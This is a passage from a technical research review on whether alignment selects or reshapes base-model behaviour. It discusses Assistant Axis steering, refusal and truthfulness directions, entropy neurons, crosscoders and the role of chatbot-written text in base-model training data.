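In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the models' ordinary answers, given without a role, were only 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine components they were between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so the assistant is extreme only on the first component.

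Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average over fully played roles. In the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made the aligned models more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, when a user asked Qwen where it came from while it was playing an economist, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after steering it described a birthplace in São Paulo.

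Ordinary text can also move an aligned model along the axis. In simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis. Requests for technical explanations or edits kept the models near the assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. This makes it plausible that a few words of an answer could also move them, though the study averaged over whole answers and didn't test openings.

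The axis captures only part of the network's activity. In answers to real users' messages, all the role components together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the answer's topic and sentence structure.

#### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the aligned model. For every individual role, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. They conclude that these ways of distinguishing characters probably come from pre-training.

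However, the base model was reading text that the aligned model had written. A ghost's monologue differs from a consultant's report in vocabulary, tone and layout, and a network that predicts text well has to represent those differences. The high cosines therefore show that the base model distinguishes these characters in nearly the same way as the aligned model. They don't show where the base model's activations would fall on the axis when it writes its own answer to a question, with or without "Sure," supplied as the opening.

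The cosine of 0.99 may also exaggerate the match. Activations often have a large component that is the same for all texts, which can dominate the cosine unless researchers subtract it. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The principal components are better evidence because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector before calculating them.

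Steering gives more direct evidence that the axis affects what a base model writes. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the aligned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They started the text with phrases such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as" and sampled 400 completions per phrase at each steering strength.

Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis produced more descriptions of supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and fewer of religious or spiritual purposes. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Outgoing or anxious traits became less common in Gemma's output, and creative or curious ones in Llama's. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis starts as a direction for helpful human characters and that post-training adds further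 associations, such as being an AI.

A vector from the aligned model has an intelligible effect in the base model, which is good evidence that base models already have some of what an "assistant" setting would need. Such an effect would be unlikely if post-training had built the relevant mechanisms from nothing. But the test can't show that the base model uses this exact direction on its own, because the vector came from the aligned model. The researchers also classified the completions by topic and didn't measure their entropy, so we don't know whether steering made the base model more predictable or only moved it from one varied set of characters to another.

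### Truthfulness and refusal

Du and colleagues compared directions for two narrower properties across several pairs of models. The truthfulness directions of Llama-3.1-8B and its aligned versions had a high cosine similarity. To see whether they were interchangeable, the researchers used each direction to classify statements as true or false from the aligned model's activations. They tested on one set of statements at a time and calculated the direction from the other sets. Accuracy in the aligned model, in per cent, was:

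| Statements about | Aligned model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Where inventors lived | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General science | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's direction did as well on average as the aligned model's own, and it was equally good for steering. When Du and colleagues pushed the aligned model to call true statements false and false ones true, the base direction achieved 66% to 90% of the largest possible change, compared with 62% to 88% for the aligned model's direction. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. Post-training seems to leave this direction almost unchanged.

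Refusal was different. The researchers calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then added it while the models answered 100 harmless requests. If the direction controls refusal, the models should start to decline requests that they would normally answer. With its own direction, the Llama base model went from refusing 1% of them to 59%. The aligned models refused:

| Aligned model | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
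|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only (Tulu) | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction worked well in only one of the four models, and in Llama its cosine similarity with the directions from both aligned versions was very low. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less inclined to refuse. But that model wasn't trained from the fine-tuned Tulu model. Different developers trained the two on different data, so the difference between 85% and 8% can't be attributed to a particular stage of training.

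Some of the mismatch may come from the method. For Llama, the researchers chose the token position that worked best in each model, which was the fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. For Qwen and Gemma, they used the same position and layer in both versions, and the base direction still transferred poorly, so the difference in position can't be the whole explanation. The mismatch may also arise because the base direction partly represents whether a request is harmful. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so averaging its activations over all of them combines a few refusals with many cases in which it complied.

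Transfer from an aligned model to its base model works better. Du and colleagues credit Kissane and colleagues (2024) with showing that a refusal direction from an aligned model can make its base model refuse. The base model can therefore already turn certain activations into a refusal, and post-training may mainly change when those activations occur. Context can also have a strong effect without any steering. In *base llms refuse too*, one of the researchers reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the openly documented Pile corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. When the prompt began by describing a chat with a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, although many of the refusals were clumsy.

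Du and colleagues tested how models represent factual knowledge. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced a single activation with the corresponding one from a true statement, and checked whether the answer changed from "FALSE" to "TRUE". The positions where this worked were almost the same in the base and aligned Llama models, with correlations of at least 0.98. In contrast to the previous result, putting a base model's activations into its aligned version nearly always worked, while the reverse often failed. Post-training kept the old representations usable but also developed new ones that did not have this effect in the base model.

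These results suggest that neither selection nor reshaping alone explains alignment as a whole. The truthfulness direction fits selection, the new knowledge representations fit reshaping, and refusal partly fits both.

### Entropy neurons

A change in confidence might also come from neurons that control confidence directly. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which earlier research had found in the last layers of language models. These neurons make the next-token distribution sharper or flatter while hardly changing the ranking of the tokens, much as temperature does.

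Entropy neurons work through the normalisation step just before the network calculates its token scores. An ordinary neuron adds a vector that raises the scores of some tokens relative to others. An entropy neuron's vector raises or lowers all the scores by nearly the same amount. This has almost no direct effect on the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. But it makes the activation vector longer. Normalisation then shrinks the whole vector back to a standard length, including the parts that distinguish one token from another, so the differences between the scores get smaller.

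For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. If an entropy neuron halves the differences between the scores, the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19% and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats, but the tokens stay in the same order.

To find these neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of neurons in the last layer with the largest output weights. From these, they chose the ten whose effect varied least from token to token, as measured by

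LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens of (W w) / (|W| |w|)

where w is the neuron's output vector, W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and |W| stands for the length of each of its rows. In five comparisons between base and aligned models from the Llama and Mistral families, the two versions shared between eight and ten of their ten entropy neurons. The shared neurons also had very similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

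The evidence rules out a change in the entropy neurons' weights, but not a change in how strongly the neurons fire. Post-training could alter earlier layers so that these neurons are less active, which would sharpen the output without changing any of the compared weights. An opening such as "Sure," could act through these neurons only by changing their activity, because it changes no weights. Measuring their activity on the same text in both models, and in the base model with and without an opening, would settle whether they contribute.

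Even if they do, they can't explain a change in a model's favourite answer, because they hardly affect the ranking of the tokens.

### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

Du and colleagues chose the properties they tested in advance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, instead searched for any differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features from the activations of two models at once. It describes each activation as a sum of a few features, and gives every feature one vector for the base model and another for the chat model:

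base activation ≈ f₁ b₁ + f₂ b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁ c₁ + f₂ c₂ + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are the same for both models. If a feature's base vector bⱼ has a length close to zero, the feature contributes only to the chat model and looks like something post-training added.

The standard crosscoder found 3,176 such chat-only features, but most of them were not specific to the chat model. Its training penalises long vectors, so when a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can reduce its base vector to zero. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of features. These errors largely disappeared with a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising vector length. Claims about new features in aligned models therefore depend heavily on the tool used to find them.

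Some chat-only features remained after the correction. One responded to false statements by the user, another to questions about personal experience such as "When were you scared?", and several to different reasons for refusing. Around 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens.

To measure how much these features matter, Minder and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations, added features from the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. Adding every feature closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the second through tenth tokens, where the gap was more than three times as large. For those early tokens, adding the most chat-specific half of a set of 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the least specific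 half closed only 6%.

Using the chat model's activations only at the template tokens worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better. The chat model seems to store part of its assistant behaviour in the template's activations, where it can influence later tokens. This may explain why Yun and colleagues found that removing the template restored much of the variety in aligned models' answers.

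These results suggest that alignment does more than strengthen directions the base model already has. But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. A base model might have a feature for false claims that it uses when continuing an argument between two people, and post-training might make that feature respond to a user's mistakes. Their study also covered only the middle layer of a small model, and the crosscoder failed to capture much of the difference between the two models later in the answer.

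### Whether a single direction can replace training

If alignment mostly activates a setting that already exists in the base model, adding one vector to that model should reproduce much of alignment's effect. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence for such a setting in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text and found that the weights hardly changed, with every set of parameters having a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original version. The neurons that promoted toxic words kept the same output vectors.

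The input to those neurons had changed. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent shift in the activations, which moved them out of the region where the toxic neurons fire. DPO reduced the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Subtracting a single toxicity direction from the original model's last layer reduced it to 0.245, about 85% of DPO's reduction, and worsened the model's prediction of ordinary text by a similar amount. But avoiding toxic words is a narrow goal, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

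*MetaSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such shifts. Let h be the activations from which the network computes its token scores, and let e₊ and e₋ be the vectors for a preferred and a rejected token. The difference between their log-probabilities is then

log P(preferred) − log P(rejected) = h · (e₊ − e₋)

DPO is designed to increase this difference, and the quickest way to do so is to move h in the direction e₊ − e₋. Averaged over many comparisons, the effect of training may be close to adding one fixed vector to h, giving h + αd. *MetaSteer* credits this approximation to Raina and colleagues (2025) and describes it as local, so it may fail when training changes the model substantially.

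The formula also shows why finding a direction in the base model can't tell us whether alignment selects or reshapes. Adding αd multiplies the odds of "tea" against "coffee" by exp(α d · (e_tea − e_coffee)). If d is perpendicular to the difference between the two words' vectors, the odds at that step stay the same, as the selection view requires. If the exponent is 2.5, the odds go from 60:40 to about 95:5. A single direction already in the base model can therefore reshape the choice between two assistant-like answers.

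Experiments with larger models suggest that one vector captures only part of what training does. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured how often a model answers from a text it is given. Before training, the model followed the text on 46.7% of 137 questions. Steering it along a direction it already had raised this to 58.4%, and DPO raised it to 75.9%, so steering recovered 40% of DPO's gain. The effect was specific to the direction. At a slightly higher strength, steering helped on 11.7% of questions and hurt on 1.5%, while a random vector of matched size helped on 1.5% and hurt on 2.9%.

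In that comparison, a prompt asking the model to rely on the text did about as well as steering (55.5% and 56.9%, respectively). Using both gave 60.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the prompt alone. This is roughly what we would expect if the prompt already moved the activations along the same direction, but similar scores can have other causes, and 137 questions are too few to detect a modest additional effect.

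Researchers may also extract a poor vector even when a good one exists. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared several ways of extracting a vector with training one for each layer on 400 instructions, across nine behaviours and 18 models. For writing in bullet points, extraction scored 0.88 and training 0.89. For writing in French, like a pirate or like a grumpy critic, the extracted vectors did no better than leaving the model unsteered, while the trained ones scored between 0.19 and 0.43. Layout appears to be unusually easy to control with a simple average. A failed attempt to steer a base model into behaving like an assistant would therefore be weak evidence that no suitable vector exists.

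General preferences are harder to reduce to one vector. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) took the average difference between preferred and rejected answers to 1,000 varied requests and added it to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. This lowered a measure of disagreement with people's preferences from 6.99 to 5.39, so the average direction carries some information about quality. The paper argues that a fixed vector can't do much better, because what makes an answer better depends on the request. For example, extra detail may improve an explanation of photosynthesis but spoil a one-line birthday greeting.

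Post-training can also give a new use to a direction the base model already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. A direction calculated from the base model's activations was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack as the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack, so although the base model already represented something relevant, the network acted on it only after training.

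This case fits neither view well in its simple form. Comparing only the two directions would suggest that training had changed little, while steering only the base model would suggest that the ability was absent. The steering result matters more for the question about openings, because an opening can work only through connections that already exist. If no later layer responds to the right direction, moving the base model's activations along it will have no effect.

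### How to test whether an opening works through a direction

None of these experiments tracked a base model's activations while an opening lowered the entropy of its output. Minder and colleagues came closest. They measured how middle-layer activations affect predictions near the start of an answer, but they compared two models rather than one model with and without an opening.

A direct test would begin by finding an assistant direction in the base model without using an aligned model's text. Researchers could sample many of the base model's own continuations of the same questions, separate those that read like an assistant's answer from forum posts and lists of questions, and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. They would have to match the texts for length and topic and leave out the opening words, because otherwise the direction might only represent having just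 read an opening such as "Sure".

They would then give the base model new questions, starting some answers with "Sure," and others with control openings of equal length and probability. At each token after the opening, they would record the entropy and the projection of the activations onto the direction. If the opening works through the direction, the projection should rise when entropy falls, and openings that raise the projection more should lower entropy more.

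A correlation of this kind wouldn't show which change causes the other, or whether both follow from the model recognising the genre. To find out, the researchers could keep the opening but stop the activations from moving along the direction. Lu and colleagues developed a suitable tool, called activation capping, to keep aligned models near the assistant's end of the axis. In its upper-limit form, it replaces the activations h with

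h − v × max(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the direction scaled to length 1 and τ is the limit. If the projection is 5 and the limit is 3, the formula subtracts 2v. If the projection is already below 3, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

Suppose that the average entropy per token is 2.0 nats after the control openings and 0.8 after "Sure,". Suppose also that capping the projection after "Sure," at its usual level after a control opening raises the entropy from 0.8 to 1.7. The direction would then account for 0.9 of the 1.2-nat fall, or 75%. If capping raised entropy only to 0.9, most of the fall would have another cause. The researchers would need to repeat the test with random directions, because any disturbance to the activations might raise entropy. They should also test whether adding the direction without the opening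 lowers entropy, and check that any fall isn't due to the model repeating itself.

Applying the same cap to the aligned model would test whether alignment permanently uses the direction. If the aligned model's output entropy rose most of the way to the base model's level, the opening and post-training would share a mechanism. If it stayed low, post-training would make the output predictable in another way.

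## Where a base model's assistant-like text comes from

A base model can only continue an assistant-style opening using patterns it learned from its training data. Some of those patterns may come from human writing that resembles an assistant's, such as manuals, tutoring sessions, advice columns and customer service replies. Others may come from chatbots, whose answers people have posted on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers also now train base models on instruction data, much of it written by aligned models.

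A behaviour can be "already in the base model" because the model was trained on text from an earlier aligned chatbot. Suppose one company's alignment shifts its chatbot from recommending tea 60% of the time to 95%. Users post the chatbot's answers online, and a second company trains a base model on them. After "Sure,", the new base model recommends tea 95% of the time, and aligning it doesn't change that rate. Comparing the second base model with its aligned version would support the selection view, and that view would be right for this pair. But the 95% rate exists only because alignment reshaped an earlier model. Low entropy could arise in the same way, if the base model learned predictable answers from a chatbot that alignment had made predictable.

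### Assistant-like behaviour before ChatGPT

Base models could act as assistants before there was any ChatGPT text to learn from. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) put example dialogues between a person and a helpful assistant before a base model's input, and the model continued in the assistant's role. This is good evidence that a model can learn the role from human text alone. But the dialogues showed the model what to imitate, which a one-word opening does not do.

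Pythia 12B is another early case, trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020. It refused every harmful request after a short description of a polite AI assistant.

Llama-2's pre-training data also seems to predate ChatGPT. Meta's model card gives a cutoff of September 2022, so ChatGPT transcripts can't explain why the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" made the Llama-2-7B base model refuse nearly all harmful requests. However, Meta hasn't published the corpus, and instruction datasets and GPT-3 outputs were already online by then.

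The nudging experiment is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-70B. According to Meta, that model's pre-training data runs to December 2023, so it could include about a year of chatbot answers. Repeating the entropy measurements with Llama-2-70b as the base model would be an easy check, since Fei and colleagues have already nudged that model successfully.

Lu and colleagues found human archetypes, such as consultants and coaches, along the Assistant Axis in base models, which also suggests that assistant-like text has human sources. But the base models they steered were released in 2024, so chatbot text may have contributed too.

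### Instruction data in recent base models

Developers now often finish a base model with mid-training, a short stage on carefully chosen data. This data can include thousands or millions of instructions with answers, but the model still learns by predicting the next token, and developers still call it a base model.

Outsiders can't tell how much of this data some of the models in the experiments were trained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) point out that the pre-training datasets of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are not public, and argue that this has led to spurious conclusions about what fine-tuning does.

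The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 95% of the 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo-2's main training stage came from the web. The mid-training pool included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of benchmark questions rewritten as instructions. According to *OLMoE* (2024), FLAN made up 16.7% of the 100-billion-token sample used with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange made up another 2.5%.

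FLAN's answers are mostly short and plain, so they teach a model to follow an instruction with an answer, but not to begin with "Sure". They may still help explain why OLMo-2 had the smallest gap in BF between base and aligned models in Yang and colleagues' comparison, since a base model that has learned to follow questions with answers produces fewer kinds of text after a question. Milder post-training could also have produced the small gap.

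Olmo 3 had a wider range of such data. Its developers deliberately kept questions, answers and chats out of the 5.9-trillion-token main stage and saved them for the 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The composition in *Olmo 3* (2025) adds up to:

| Mid-training data | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32.4% | High-scoring pages from Common Crawl |
| Code | 20.0% | GitHub files, and Python programs rewritten by a model |
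| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | New problems with solutions, rewritten web pages |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% | Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Step-by-step reasoning from models such as QwQ and Gemini |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% | FLAN and the fine-tuning data for Tulu 3 |

The last three rows total about 28 billion tokens, which is less than 0.5% of the base model's training but still a lot compared with what alignment typically uses. The Tulu 3 data alone has 1.1 billion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as LIMA's whole fine-tuning set, and is the same kind of data that turned Llama 3.1 into the Tulu chat models. Since supervised fine-tuning also uses next-token prediction, Olmo 3's base model has in effect already had some supervised fine-tuning, without the chat template.

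Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's semantic diversity, but that base model had already seen instructions and reasoning traces. They also measured the base model's diversity after mid-training, so their figures leave out any variety that mid-training removed. QwQ, one of the two models that supplied the Think line's fine-tuning data, also supplied 1.9 billion tokens of the mid-training mix.

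Even the main stage may contain chatbot text, since Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024. Its developers ranked these pages with a quality classifier whose training examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with ChatGPT. The best-ranked pages could then appear up to seven times in the training data. Such a classifier will tend to give higher scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answer, whoever wrote them. It would also be hard to measure how much of the corpus chatbots wrote by searching for their style, because a careful human explanation can look much the same.

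Qwen3 was probably trained on far more synthetic text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, including "trillions of text tokens" generated by Qwen2.5 models as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Two trillion would already be more than 5% of the corpus. The report doesn't give a separate figure for instruction data. But this data is a plausible reason why Qwen3 base models already write orderly answers in numbered steps, and why the 8-billion-parameter base model had a BF of only 1.23 on mathematics.

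The practice has continued in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a new base model whose training uses Olmo 3's mid-training mix, including its instructions and reasoning traces. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models. Most of this was rephrased web text rather than conversation, so it could pass on the phrasing of the model that wrote it without teaching the assistant's role.

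### What the added data does to a base model

The Olmo 3 developers ran mid-training on one of their intermediate mixes with and without the instructions and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including this data raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and scores improved in every category they tested. This is close to the experiment needed here, but they did not compare the entropy or variety of the two models' answers.

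A smaller test shows how easily mid-training can change what a base model writes. The developers trained on the Tulu 3 data with and without the special tokens of a chat template. After training with the tokens, the base model kept producing them in its own output. Its GSM8K score dropped from 49.4% to zero, largely because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When ordinary words replaced the special tokens, the score was 46.0%. The final mix used only blank lines between messages. Chat markers in a base model's output could therefore come from data added during mid-training rather than from ordinary web pages.

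Judging alignment by how little it has to change these models is also somewhat circular. The Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned candidate base models and used the results to help choose the final mid-training mix. If a small amount of fine-tuning then works well, that is partly because the developers selected a base model that responds well to it.

### Reinforcement learning on known mixtures

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training their own base models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, from scratch. Most of the models learned from mathematical web pages and code, plus one or more sets of problems with solutions in a recognisable format:

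- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, with solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote as programs.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, with programs by Mixtral-8x7B in a different format.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in ordinary language by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

The researchers mixed these problems into the general corpus without a chat template. They then trained the models on GSM8K problems using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

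When the pre-training mixture contained all three sets, the 150-million-parameter model at first used several formats. Before the end of its first pass through the GSM8K problems, it was writing almost everything in TinyGSM's format, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. The 1-billion-parameter model, pre-trained on the same mixture, settled on ordinary language, even though that had been its least common format and its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start.

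At the smaller size too, the base model's mix of answer formats was a poor guide to which format would dominate after further training. One model, trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM-style answers were again more accurate, but further training favoured the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The final model was less accurate than the one with four copies.

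These results partly support the selection view, because every format that became dominant was present in the pre-training data. But selection here can include large changes in frequency, since training sometimes made a minority format almost universal. Neither a format's initial frequency nor its accuracy reliably predicted whether it would become dominant. A stronger KL penalty slowed this concentration. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language answers in the smaller model, with about the same final accuracy.

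Reinforcement learning also changed the answers within a format. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained one model only on TinyGSM, so there was no other format to choose. Reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy and made its programs more uniform in small details, such as the quotation marks around comments. Some of the gains carried over to harder problems. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, although its reinforcement learning had used only school-level problems.

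Language models had written the solutions in all three sets, which is the most important fact for the question about openings. The training records show that the winning format in the smaller model came from GPT-3.5. Without those records, a researcher might have concluded that the base models learned to write neat solutions from ordinary web pages and that reinforcement learning merely brought this out.

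The study used small models and one subject, and it didn't test openings. But its models would suit such a test well, because researchers would know exactly how many examples of each format were in the training data and who wrote them. They could supply the first few tokens of each format and measure the entropy of what followed.

### Testing openings on models without chatbot text

Training a model only on old text can exclude chatbots almost completely. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter base model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% came from one collection of digitised library books. The corpus also includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings and a small amount of written dialogue, so it has examples of people answering questions but no chatbot conversations.

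Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, following LIMA. Apart from a short list of function words, each answer could use only words from one particular historical document. The instructions, however, were written by a modern model, Claude Opus. They report that their instruction-tuned versions performed about as well as other historical models that had learned from modern language models. This suggests that the ability to answer instructions can come from human text alone. But it took a thousand examples to bring out that ability, so it's still unclear whether a short opening would be enough.

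Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a 13-billion-parameter base model on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. They compared the two models on standard benchmarks but not on how they respond to openings. That test remains to be done, and the *talkie* code repository offers both base models.

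Researchers could easily measure the entropy of both models' answers after an assistant-style opening and after matched controls. They should also include an opening suited to older print, such as "In reply to your inquiry,", because printed answers may rarely have started with "Sure,". If an opening greatly lowered entropy in the historical model, chatbots could not be the reason.

A weaker effect in the historical model would be harder to explain, because old books differ in many ways from the twin's web pages, which include forums, recipes and help pages as well as any chatbot answers. The historical text is also full of scanning errors, which could keep entropy high after any opening. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation,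 and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The historical model also has information about the United Nations, so its training text must include some later material.

The historical model's post-training also suggests that alignment may do more than select from the corpus. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar works, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during preference training. After preference training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles". Old books also contain numbered lists, but the developers attribute this modern habit to the AI judge's feedback.

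A cleaner comparison would change only the assistant-like data. Researchers could take one checkpoint from the end of Olmo 3's main stage and train two copies of it further, for the same number of tokens. One copy would get the full mid-training mix, and the other would get that mix with ordinary web pages in place of the instructions, reasoning traces and synthetic questions and answers. Researchers would then run the same test with assistant-style openings on both copies.

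If "Sure," lowers entropy nearly as much in the second copy as in the first, most of the effect doesn't depend on the added data. If it has little effect in the second copy, the opening mostly brings out what the first copy learned in mid-training. Both copies would still have trained on chatbot answers in web pages, so researchers would also need a pair whose main training stage used only pages collected before November 2022.
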